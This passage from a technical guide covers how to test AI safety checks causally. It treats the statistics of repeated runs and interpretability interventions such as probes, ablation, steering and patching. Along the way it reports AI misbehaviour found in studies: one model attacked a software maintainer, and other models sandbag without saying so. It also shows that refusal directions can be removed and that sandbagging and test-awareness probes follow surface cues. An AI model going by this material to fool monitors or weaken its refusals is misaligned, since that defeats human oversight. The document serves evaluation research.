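Even if the veto's verdict never changes in 300 runs with a placebo change, the true rate of false responses could be above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials with no recorded side effects. For 300 runs, the upper limit on the rate is 1% at 95% confidence and about 1.5% at 99%.

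The same bound applies to missed dangers. A veto that blocks 300 out of 300 deletions that lack a backup may still miss one in 100. The bound is looser with fewer runs. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded attacks by Mythos 5 in all 25 runs with all 16 edits, but the model's chance of stopping could still be as high as 11%.

### Runs from the same scenario

All of these calculations assume independent runs. But an engineer who writes 40 scenarios and runs each one 25 times doesn't have 1,000 independent runs, because the wording of a scenario affects all 25 of its verdicts. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if each scenario always gets the same verdict. With m runs per scenario, the number of runs has to be divided by the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies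 in Educational Research* gives as

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

With ρ = 0.3 and m = 25, the design effect is 8.2, so the 1,000 runs carry the information of about 122 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over more scenarios helps a great deal:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 8.2 | 122 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 |
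| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Running the 40 scenarios more often hardly helps, since even infinitely many runs of each would give only as much information as 40 / 0.3, or about 133, independent runs. The value of ρ is a guess until the engineer estimates it from a small pilot.

Treating related results as independent can make a finding look much more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. Jia used the seven collections of prompts, not the thousands of records in them, as the units of the main comparison. The full agent beat the comparison version in all seven, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if neither version were better.

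How much the scenarios matter also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the engineer's claim covers only those 40 scenarios, repeated runs keep improving the estimate. But a company wants to know about deletions it hasn't seen yet, and for that claim the relevant figure is 122.

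A simple way to allow for clustering is to resample whole scenarios. This means drawing 40 scenarios at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and recalculating the effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this with questions that each came in six paraphrases, then checked the method by comparing two samples of the same model. On one set of questions, the interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the 5% expected of a 95% interval. An engineer can check the intervals for the backup veto in the same way, by comparing the veto with itself. If far more than 5% of the intervals exclude zero, they are too narrow.

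### Matched pairs

The loss from clustering is smaller when both arms use the same scenarios. A scenario that makes the veto likely to block tends to do so with and without the backup, and this shared tendency cancels when the engineer takes the difference within each pair.

Suppose the engineer runs 100 scenarios, each once with the backup and once without:

| | Allows with backup | Blocks with backup |
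|---|---|---|
| **Blocks without backup** | 18 | 16 |
| **Allows without backup** | 62 | 4 |

The block rate is 34% without a backup and 20% with one, a difference of 14 points. The interval for that difference is 2 to 26 points if the analysis treats the arms as unrelated, and 5 to 23 points if it uses the pairs.

The usual significance test for such data is the exact McNemar test. It ignores the 78 pairs in which both verdicts agree, since they don't favour either direction. If the backup made no difference, each of the other 22 pairs would be equally likely to change either way, like a fair coin. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction:

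p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + C(22,2) + C(22,3) + C(22,4)] / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004,

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 22. A fair coin would rarely do this, so the backup probably does affect the verdict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious, with a false-alarm rate that stayed below 4% when it was supposed to be 5%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives 0.0026 here. It never exceeded the 5% rate in any of the 9,595 situations they examined. Both versions need independent pairs, so 25 pairs from one scenario cannot count as 25.

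Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used the test in a study of agents on long security tasks. Each pair consisted of two runs of the same generated task, one with a useful hint and one with a placebo message of equal length. The main outcome was whether the agent found a piece of information it would need later. The researchers used a five-task pilot only for planning and ran the study on 92 new tasks. Five placebo runs crashed, leaving 87 pairs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29 pairs favoured the hint and 3 favoured the placebo (p = 0.0000026). The researchers recalculated the result as if all five crashed runs had succeeded and again as if all had failed, and the p-value was no higher in either case.

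In a repeat of the study with the same design on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1 pair favoured the hint and 19 favoured the placebo (p = 0.00004). The hint had helped the earlier model but hindered this one. A large sample gives a precise result for the model tested, but that result may not hold after an upgrade.

The pilot also shows that a handful of runs can mislead. The agent found the information in 4 of 5 placebo runs but only 2 of 5 runs with no message, which made it look as if any interruption helped. In the full study, the rates were 65% with the placebo and 73% without a message.

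### When a test finds no effect

On Gemini 3.7 Flash, Shao and colleagues also compared how often the agent completed the whole task. It succeeded in 31% of runs with the hint and 44% with the placebo. In the 40 pairs where only one run succeeded, it was the hint run 14 times and the placebo run 26 times. This difference is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08), which means only that the data did not rule out zero effect. The 95% interval for the hint's effect runs from a loss of about 27 points to roughly zero, so the hint may well have done serious harm.

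A report of no effect should therefore give the smallest effect the test could have detected, which is 2.8 standard errors for 80% power. If a veto blocks about 20% of the time, a test with 100 runs per arm can detect only effects of about 16 points or more. Kaplan reports the smallest detectable effect for a study of whether training on harmful medical advice changed a model's behaviour elsewhere. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, there was no significant change in how self-interested the model's answers were or how often it refused harmful requests. The test could have detected a 3-point change in self-interest but only a 15-point change in refusals, so the refusal result is much weaker evidence of no change.

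To claim that a cue does *not* matter, the engineer needs an *equivalence test*. The engineer first chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction, and can then claim equivalence if the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.) Suppose the word "production" has no effect on a veto that blocks 20% of the time. With 300 runs per arm, the interval would extend more than 5 points either side of the estimate, so the test would fail even if the two arms gave identical rates. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,100 runs per arm. Matched pairs reduce that number if the veto rarely changes its verdict between identical runs.

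A successful equivalence test shows equivalence only under the conditions tested. When Kaplan's model reasoned before answering, its self-interested answers barely changed. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice.

### Many comparisons and plans made in advance

An engineer looking for the cue behind a veto may try 20 words. If none of them matters and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The 18-to-4 split above would fail this test if it were the best of 20 results, because even its mid-p value of 0.0026 is over the limit of 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg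 procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the cues it reports, which suits a first search. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, so that the user can't count only the ones that worked.

Choosing a result because it is large also exaggerates it. Kaplan first ran a broad set of questions, then picked the two behaviours that had shifted most clearly and wrote new questions for them. The shift in self-interest fell from about 18 points in the first run to 12 points on the new questions. The same thing happens when an engineer tries several score thresholds for a veto and reports the one that makes the veto look most responsive.

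The remedy is to choose on one set of scenarios and test on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make when adjusting a test. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final result. For the backup veto, all versions of a scenario should go into the same set, or the final test will contain near-copies of the tuning cases.

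NAAIMES also recommends several trials per item, a power calculation, reported uncertainty and a plan registered before the test. The plan should name the main outcome, the number of runs, the statistical test and how crashed runs will be treated. Fixing the number of runs matters because an engineer who keeps adding runs until the difference is significant will raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. Shao and colleagues' frozen plan did not cover crashed runs, so they added a rule before looking at the outcomes and disclosed the change.

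This guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents or of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. A causal test of a veto often involves both an agent and the likelihood of a behavior, so its designers still have to decide what counts as an independent run and how small an effect must be to ignore.

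## Testing whether a decision uses a model's internal representation

The tests described so far change a component's input and record its output. A developer who has the model's weights can also intervene between the two. If the backup veto is a language model, its internal numbers may differ depending on whether the storage listing includes a backup. The developer can replace the numbers produced by one listing with those produced by the other and see whether the verdict changes.

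Such tests matter especially for safety checks that read a model's internals, such as the probes Google uses to catch misuse of its Gemini models. A probe can be accurate even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the representation the probe reads. The behaviour could then change, perhaps after further training, without any change in the probe's output.

### Activations, directions and probes

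A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer takes these vectors as input and updates them. The numbers are the model's *activations*. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 40 layers, and each vector h contains 5,120 numbers.

A *direction* v is a vector of length 1 in the same space as h. The dot product v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far h extends along v. If v·h is high when the backup is missing and low when it exists, a developer can read the backup's status from the activations.

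One way to find such a direction is the *difference of means*: average the activations over cases without a backup, subtract the average over cases with one, and scale the result to length 1. Another is to train a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, writes as

ŷ = g(Wh + b).

Training fits W and b to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single row of numbers, which gives the direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, while low accuracy means that it is absent or the probe is too simple to detect it.

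An activation can contain information that does not affect the verdict. Suppose the veto's activation has only two numbers, h = (n, w), where n is 1 if the listing shows no backup and w is 1 if the word "production" appears. The veto blocks when w = 1, regardless of n. A probe that reads n is always right about the backup, even though changing n would never change the verdict. Reading only w, the cue, would also give the right answer about the backup in 98% of the logged episodes.

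*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a possible case of unused information in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions changed its behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions. The network may not use those facts, or it may use them through directions that the probes did not find.

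### Probes that follow a cue

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from cues by training probes without any examples of their target. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected horseless images that this probe wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second probe to tell them from other horseless images. The second probe could learn only what tends to accompany horses, such as grass. On new images, probes trained this way detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

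The ordinary probes also seem to rely on the same cues. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between ordinary probes for a sink and for a toilet. The researchers also looked at which parts of a picture mattered. They found that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the building probe often responded to the upper corners, perhaps because sky appears there. With only 100 training images and a very large number of activations, a probe can rely on many different cues. Probes trained on more data may do better.

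The same thing happens in language models. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that are supposed to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one such probe on Llama-3.1-8B and another on data in which both kinds of prompt came in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

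| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from an evaluation dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe follows the format almost perfectly. The second probe looks much better, but it may be relying on another cue, because all the user prompts came from one collection of chats and all the test prompts came from other datasets.

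A cue that always accompanies the state can mislead even researchers who look for it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell three types of reasoning apart, and it was right every time. Each type came from a different benchmark. When the researchers subtracted everything that the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the reply could predict, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the level of chance. They concluded that format explained the whole separation. But because each benchmark matched exactly one type of reasoning, the subtraction would also have removed any representation of the reasoning type. These data therefore cannot show whether the probe detected format or reasoning. Adjustment from logs has the same problem of overlap.

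Safety monitors often respond to text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes that detect bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt asking for it, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. A developer would want such a probe mainly for cases where the text reveals nothing.

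### Removing, adding and patching

Better training data can stop a probe from relying on a cue, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Three types of intervention are common.

**Ablation** projects the direction out of the activation:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Afterwards v·h′ = 0, so the rest of the model can no longer read anything along v from this activation.

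**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

**Patching** needs two matched runs, for example run A with a backup and run B without one. The developer replaces activations in one run with those from the other, either completely or only within a chosen subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions. If the columns of a matrix V are k perpendicular directions of length 1, patching that subspace from B into A gives

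h_A′ = h_A + VVᵀ(h_B − h_A).

Multiplying by VVᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the runs that lies in the subspace. If k equals the full number of dimensions, h_A′ equals h_B.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying in one direction tests whether activations are sufficient for a behaviour, and copying in the other tests whether they are necessary. For a veto that blocks when the backup is missing, the tests are:

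| Operation | Result to look for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project the direction out of runs without a backup | The veto stops blocking | Necessity |
| Add the direction to runs with a backup | The veto starts blocking | Sufficiency |
| Patch activations from a run with a backup into one without | The veto stops blocking | Necessity |
| Patch activations from a run without a backup into one with | The veto starts blocking | Sufficiency |

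Patching has the advantage of using values the model actually produced. Projecting out sets v·h to 0, which the veto never receives in practice if v·h is usually 5 with a backup and 9 without one. Setting a part's whole output to zero raises the same concern. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, warns that this always takes the model outside its normal range. Even patching can produce an unusual combination of values, because it joins part of one run to the rest of another.

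A result also holds only for the layers and tokens that the developer changed. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a Qwen model's output was 89% Chinese characters before any ablation. Ablating a direction associated with language made little difference in early and middle layers, but at layer 24 it lowered the share to about 18%. Later layers can restore a removed direction, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes its direction at all 80 layers of its model.

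### Random directions as a control

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can change what the model does. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that when the strength of steering varied with the context, random directions worked about as well as purpose-built ones on six of 11 tasks. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence until the developer repeats it, as a placebo test, with random directions of the same length.

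Sometimes the contrast is very clear. When *Steering the Language Axis* steered the model from English to Chinese, 99.4% of the characters came out Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal strength. Sahoo and colleagues got a less impressive result when they steered between types of reasoning. Their direction scored 40.0% on a measure of recovered accuracy, and 20 random directions averaged 31.7%. To judge such a difference, a developer can count the random directions that did at least as well as the real one. If k of N did, then

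p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

Sahoo and colleagues report p = 0.286, which corresponds to five of the 20 random directions. With 20 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test whose result must stay significant after correction for many comparisons needs more random directions.

For ablation, a random direction can be too weak a control. If the variation in Qwen3-14B's activations were spread evenly over 5,120 dimensions, a random direction would carry 1/5,120 of it, and removing it would barely disturb the model. A stricter control uses random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the direction being tested. The developer should also check that the control changed something, because otherwise its lack of effect on the behaviour under study is uninformative. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the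 text of 42 of 50 replies in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but hardly affected how often the behaviour occurred.

### Directions that mix used and unused features

A probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with others that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the direction of a probe that detects whether the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct represents a factual statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features. They ranked its 16,384 features by how much weight the probe gives each one, and then by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer is to each one. Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the top 100 for the answer.

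The researchers then removed groups of features from a model instructed to answer deceptively. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the features found only on the probe's list shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a developer who judged the intervention by the probe would have picked the wrong features.

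The shared features have a larger effect partly because the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

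### When detection and steering succeed and removal fails

Developers often accept a direction once it detects a behaviour and steers it. In June 2026 an independent researcher tested whether this is enough by comparing detection, steering and removal in four model families, for two features, refusal and sycophancy. The researcher calculated each direction both as a difference of means and with a logistic-regression probe. The write-up reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for detection in every case. Steering against the direction also always worked, with the behaviour becoming rarer as the strength increased. Removal was much less reliable:

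| Model and feature | Removal with the difference of means | Removal with the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

(The write-up also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for Mistral's difference of means. That is no better than chance and contradicts its general statement about detection, so the Mistral case may be a failure of detection as well.)

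The proposed explanation is a confound within the classes. Examples of the same class can differ in a property such as formality or sentence length. If the classes also differ in that property on average, the difference of means includes it along with whatever the model uses.

A small example shows how such a direction can pass two tests and fail the third. Suppose a veto's activation has two numbers, and the veto blocks whenever the first is above zero. The second number measures how formal the instructions are, and they tend to be more formal when the backup is missing. The fitted direction is v = (0.1, 0.995), which points almost entirely along the formality number.

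- **Detection works** because formality is a good guide to the missing backup.
- **Steering works** if the push is strong enough. Adding 20v to (−1, 0) gives (1, 19.9), and the veto switches from "allow" to "block".
- **Removal fails.** Projecting v out of (2, 3) gives about (1.68, −0.17), and the veto still blocks.

This veto depends only on the backup, yet removing the direction does not change the verdict. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may not use the state, or the developer may have removed the wrong direction.

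The researcher's protocol is meant to detect the second possibility. The developer calculates the difference of means twice, once as usual and once after removing the largest source of variation within the classes. If the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions is at least 0.80, the developer keeps the ordinary direction, and otherwise uses the corrected one. The developer then projects the chosen direction out at every token and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour. If the whole interval is on the expected side of zero, the developer can treat the model as using the direction. If not, the protocol raises an alarm. In the Gemma-2 case the similarity was 0.54, and projecting out the ordinary direction raised the behaviour by 3 points, while projecting out the corrected direction lowered it by 17.

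Across 22 combinations of model, feature and checkpoint, the protocol found a direction that passed in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. But the researcher chose the similarity threshold of 0.80 using these same cases. None of them had a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have sorted them identically. Nobody has tested 0.80 on other features, and the researcher calls this the least certain part of the proposal. An alarm doesn't prove that no suitable direction exists, since the protocol removes only one of the two it calculates.

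### What a refusal responds to

Knowing that a direction controls refusal doesn't tell us what prompted the refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of unanswerable ones, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. They used 213 sets of matched prompts and measured how each kind of refusal shifted the activations of six models. The cosine similarity between the two shifts peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, so a large part of what looks like a safety direction would also appear when a model doesn't know the answer.

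*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used patching to examine what comes before the refusal. Its main test was whether refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, depends on moral content in general or only on a narrower signal of harm. A linear probe could read moral content from the model's activations with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined.

The test went as follows:

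1. **Find the moral subspace.** Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on morally loaded and neutral text and extracted up to 16 directions that capture the difference.
2. **Match the requests.** Each pair has similar wording but opposite moral standing. In an illustrative pair, one user wants help embezzling from an employer and the other wants help managing the employer's money honestly.
3. **Choose what to measure.** At the last token before the reply, one direction indicates whether the model is about to refuse, and another whether it is about to approve or disapprove in a moral judgment.
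4. **Patch.** Activations from one request replace those from the other, first completely and then only within the first k moral directions.

The result is the *transfer*, the share of the complete patch's effect that remains when only k directions change:

R(k) = effect of patching k moral directions / effect of the complete patch.

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
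|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

As the subspace widens, moral judgment responds to more and more of it, but refusal stays near 0.24 once the subspace includes three directions. Patching the same number of random directions had almost no effect at any size, so changing more of the activation does not by itself explain the rise. The moral direction with the most variation (first row) affected neither measure, which is a reason for caution when choosing directions by how much they vary.

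A single harm direction, found separately, had a transfer to refusal of 0.33, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and not to the wider moral content the model uses in its judgments. The evidence favours harm over the rest of the moral subspace, but the harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect unexplained, so refusal must also respond to things the study did not identify.

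The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication. In the replication alone, the transfer to refusal with 16 directions was 0.20, with an interval that touched zero. The moral judgment figures come from examples shared by both runs, so the new pairs retested only the refusal column. Reblitz-Richardson gives an interval for the difference between judgment and refusal only in a related comparison that used a three-direction moral subspace. The difference there was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. It would take about 140 pairs to tell whether that difference is distinguishable from zero.

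Another limitation is that both measures record how far activations move along a direction, not whether the model refuses. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests. In another experiment, projecting the refusal direction out at one layer reversed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those changed from complying to refusing. Doing the same with five random directions reversed none. The refusal direction therefore affects the decision, but removing it doesn't consistently make the model comply.

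Results differed in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a comparable depth, transfer from the moral subspace was 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgment, while transfer from a single harm direction was only 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to respond to moral content broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to tell which pattern it follows. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. Its refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the request, but Reblitz-Richardson had built them from overlapping examples, which made a high value almost inevitable. Later, in the model's reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. So a finding about what refusal responds to in one model may not hold for another, even when both refuse the same requests.

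### Tracing a safety verdict through a model

Patching can also show where in a model the monitored state stops influencing the verdict. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. The models had to judge whether a request was safe given a picture. Each picture and each request was harmless by itself, but the combination could be dangerous, as when a user asks "Can I cross now?" and the picture shows a red traffic light.

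The researchers built 117 minimal pairs. In 57, the picture is the same and the requests differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. In the other 60, the request is the same and the pictures differ only inside a small edited region. The image editor had also altered pixels elsewhere, so the researchers pasted only the edited region into the original picture. For each image pair, they also wrote a question to test whether the model detects the edit, such as whether the light is red.

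Three models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, but in 61 of those cases they answered the question about the hazard correctly. As with Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer, the information was available and the failure came at a later step.

To find out where, the researchers copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe run, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. They measured

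recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the verdict "safe" in that run. If the probability is 10% for the unsafe input and 90% for the safe one, and a patch raises the 10% to 50%, the recovery is 0.5.

On the pairs that the models judged correctly, the verdict formed in three stages:

1. **Early layers.** The changed word or region carries the difference. Patching the edited region of an image gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, and patching equally many random parts of the image gave at most 0.02.
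2. **Middle layers.** The text that follows the changed word or image carries it. In the image pairs this text is identical in both runs, so its activations can differ only because of the image.
3. **Later layers.** The last token before the answer carries it. Patching this token had almost no effect up to a certain layer, and from there on it restored the safe verdict almost completely.

For the text pairs, the switch to the last token came at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. For the image pairs, it came within one layer of the same point in each model.

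#### Why minimal pairs worked better than noise

Researchers have often corrupted the input with random noise rather than using a second, matched input. They then restore activations from the clean run to see which ones bring back the original verdict. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommended swapping words instead, citing tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption push a model outside its normal range.

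Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared the two methods on the 66 image pairs that the models judged correctly. They added noise to the model's representation of each unsafe image, three times per image. The verdict changed to "safe" at least once for only 28 of the 66. The typical change in the model's preference between "safe" and "unsafe" was about a third as large as the change between the two images of a pair. A minimal pair usually produces a large difference in the verdict because it replaces the hazard with something harmless and changes nothing else. Noise degrades the whole picture but leaves the hazard in it, so there is often little difference for a patch to restore. When noise did change the verdict, the switch to the last token appeared within two layers of where it had appeared with minimal pairs, so noise seems to make the test less sensitive but not misleading.

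#### One direction for the verdict

At the layer where control of the verdict shifts to the last token, the researchers calculated the average difference between safe and unsafe runs, excluding the pair being tested. Adding this direction to an unsafe run restored the safe verdict, while random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%. A direction calculated from image pairs also changed the verdict on text pairs, and vice versa. Removing the direction in the five layers around the shift left at most 28% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions left 92% to 101%.

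These results show that the direction is both sufficient and, in those layers, necessary. But the models answered "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe, so the direction might simply have stood for the word "Yes". The researchers ran two checks. Removing the direction that the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No" had almost no effect at this depth. They then reversed the instruction, so that "Yes" meant unsafe, and added the original direction again. It still moved the verdict towards safe, now the answer "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. (InternVL3 could not follow the reversed instruction well enough to test.)

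However, the direction represents the model's verdict, not the hazard. A probe on the last token predicted the models' verdicts very well, but it was no better than the models at predicting whether the combination was actually unsafe. Using the probe as a second safety check would therefore repeat the first check's mistakes.

#### Where the hazard was lost

In 59 image pairs, a model detected the hazard but called both images safe. The edited region changed the activations as much in these pairs as in correctly judged ones, but when the question was about safety, less of that change carried over to the text after the image. Activations there shifted only 9% to 20% as far as in correctly judged pairs, compared with 75% to 85% when the question was whether the hazard was present.

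This diagnosis suggests a repair that also tests it. The researchers strengthened the connection to the later text from the parts of the image that pushed that text most towards "unsafe". On image pairs they had not used to choose the settings, this recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. Making the models more likely to answer "unsafe" in general, or strengthening the connection from the whole image, recovered at most 18. Applying the targeted change in later layers, after the text has normally taken in the image, recovered only one.

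## Testing whether a model's reports depend on its internal state

A developer can also ask a model about itself. If the backup veto is a language model, it can output a report that it blocked a deletion because no backup existed, or that it was unsure. The component under test is then the report, and the monitored state is inside the model.

As with verdicts, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a report depends on the model's internal state. Suppose the veto that fires on the word "production" gives "no backup found" as the reason for every block. If a backup is missing in 190 of the 200 episodes it blocks, an engineer who checks the explanations against the storage system will find them convincing, even though all 200 are wrong about why the veto fired.

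The engineer can check whether a backup exists, but not what caused the veto. So researchers create an internal state themselves and test whether the model reports it.

### Concept injection

The best-known version is *concept injection*, which Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. It is steering followed by a question:

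1. **Extract a concept.** The model receives a request such as "Tell me about bread". The researcher records its activations just before the reply and subtracts the average for other words, which leaves a vector for "bread".
2. **Explain the experiment.** A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. **Inject.** The researcher adds the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The text of the prompt doesn't change.
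4. **Ask.** The model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. **Repeat without an injection.** These control trials give the false-alarm rate.

A second model grades the replies. A reply succeeds only if it names the right concept and claims a detection before first mentioning that concept.

Even the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded only about 20% of the time, and only when the injection had the right strength and came about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, so by the rule of three the true rate is probably below 3%. The control trials are essential because base models, which have had only the initial training on text, claimed injections so often when there were none that their claims were uninformative.

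Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims knowledge that it lacks |
| Grounding | A different state would have produced a different description | A model describes its architecture correctly because training taught it the sentence |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A steered model notices after a few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread |
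| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before putting it into words | An injection makes the model finish "I am thinking about" with the word "love" |

Grounding is the causal test. It asks for the same quantity as the test of the backup veto:

P(correct report | do(injection)) − P(correct report | do(no injection)).

For Opus 4.1, this difference is about 20 percentage points. The model's reports do depend on its internal state, but a team that relied on them would miss about four out of five injections.

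Requiring the model to report an injected thought before it names the concept helps test internality, because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. A model needs more than an urge to say "bread" to answer whether a thought seems injected, but the experiment doesn't identify what else it needs.

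A report can also depend on a model's internal state and still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no similar effect. The report therefore depended on the model's earlier activations, and anyone who controlled those activations could make the model describe a forced word as intentional.

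### Causal bypassing

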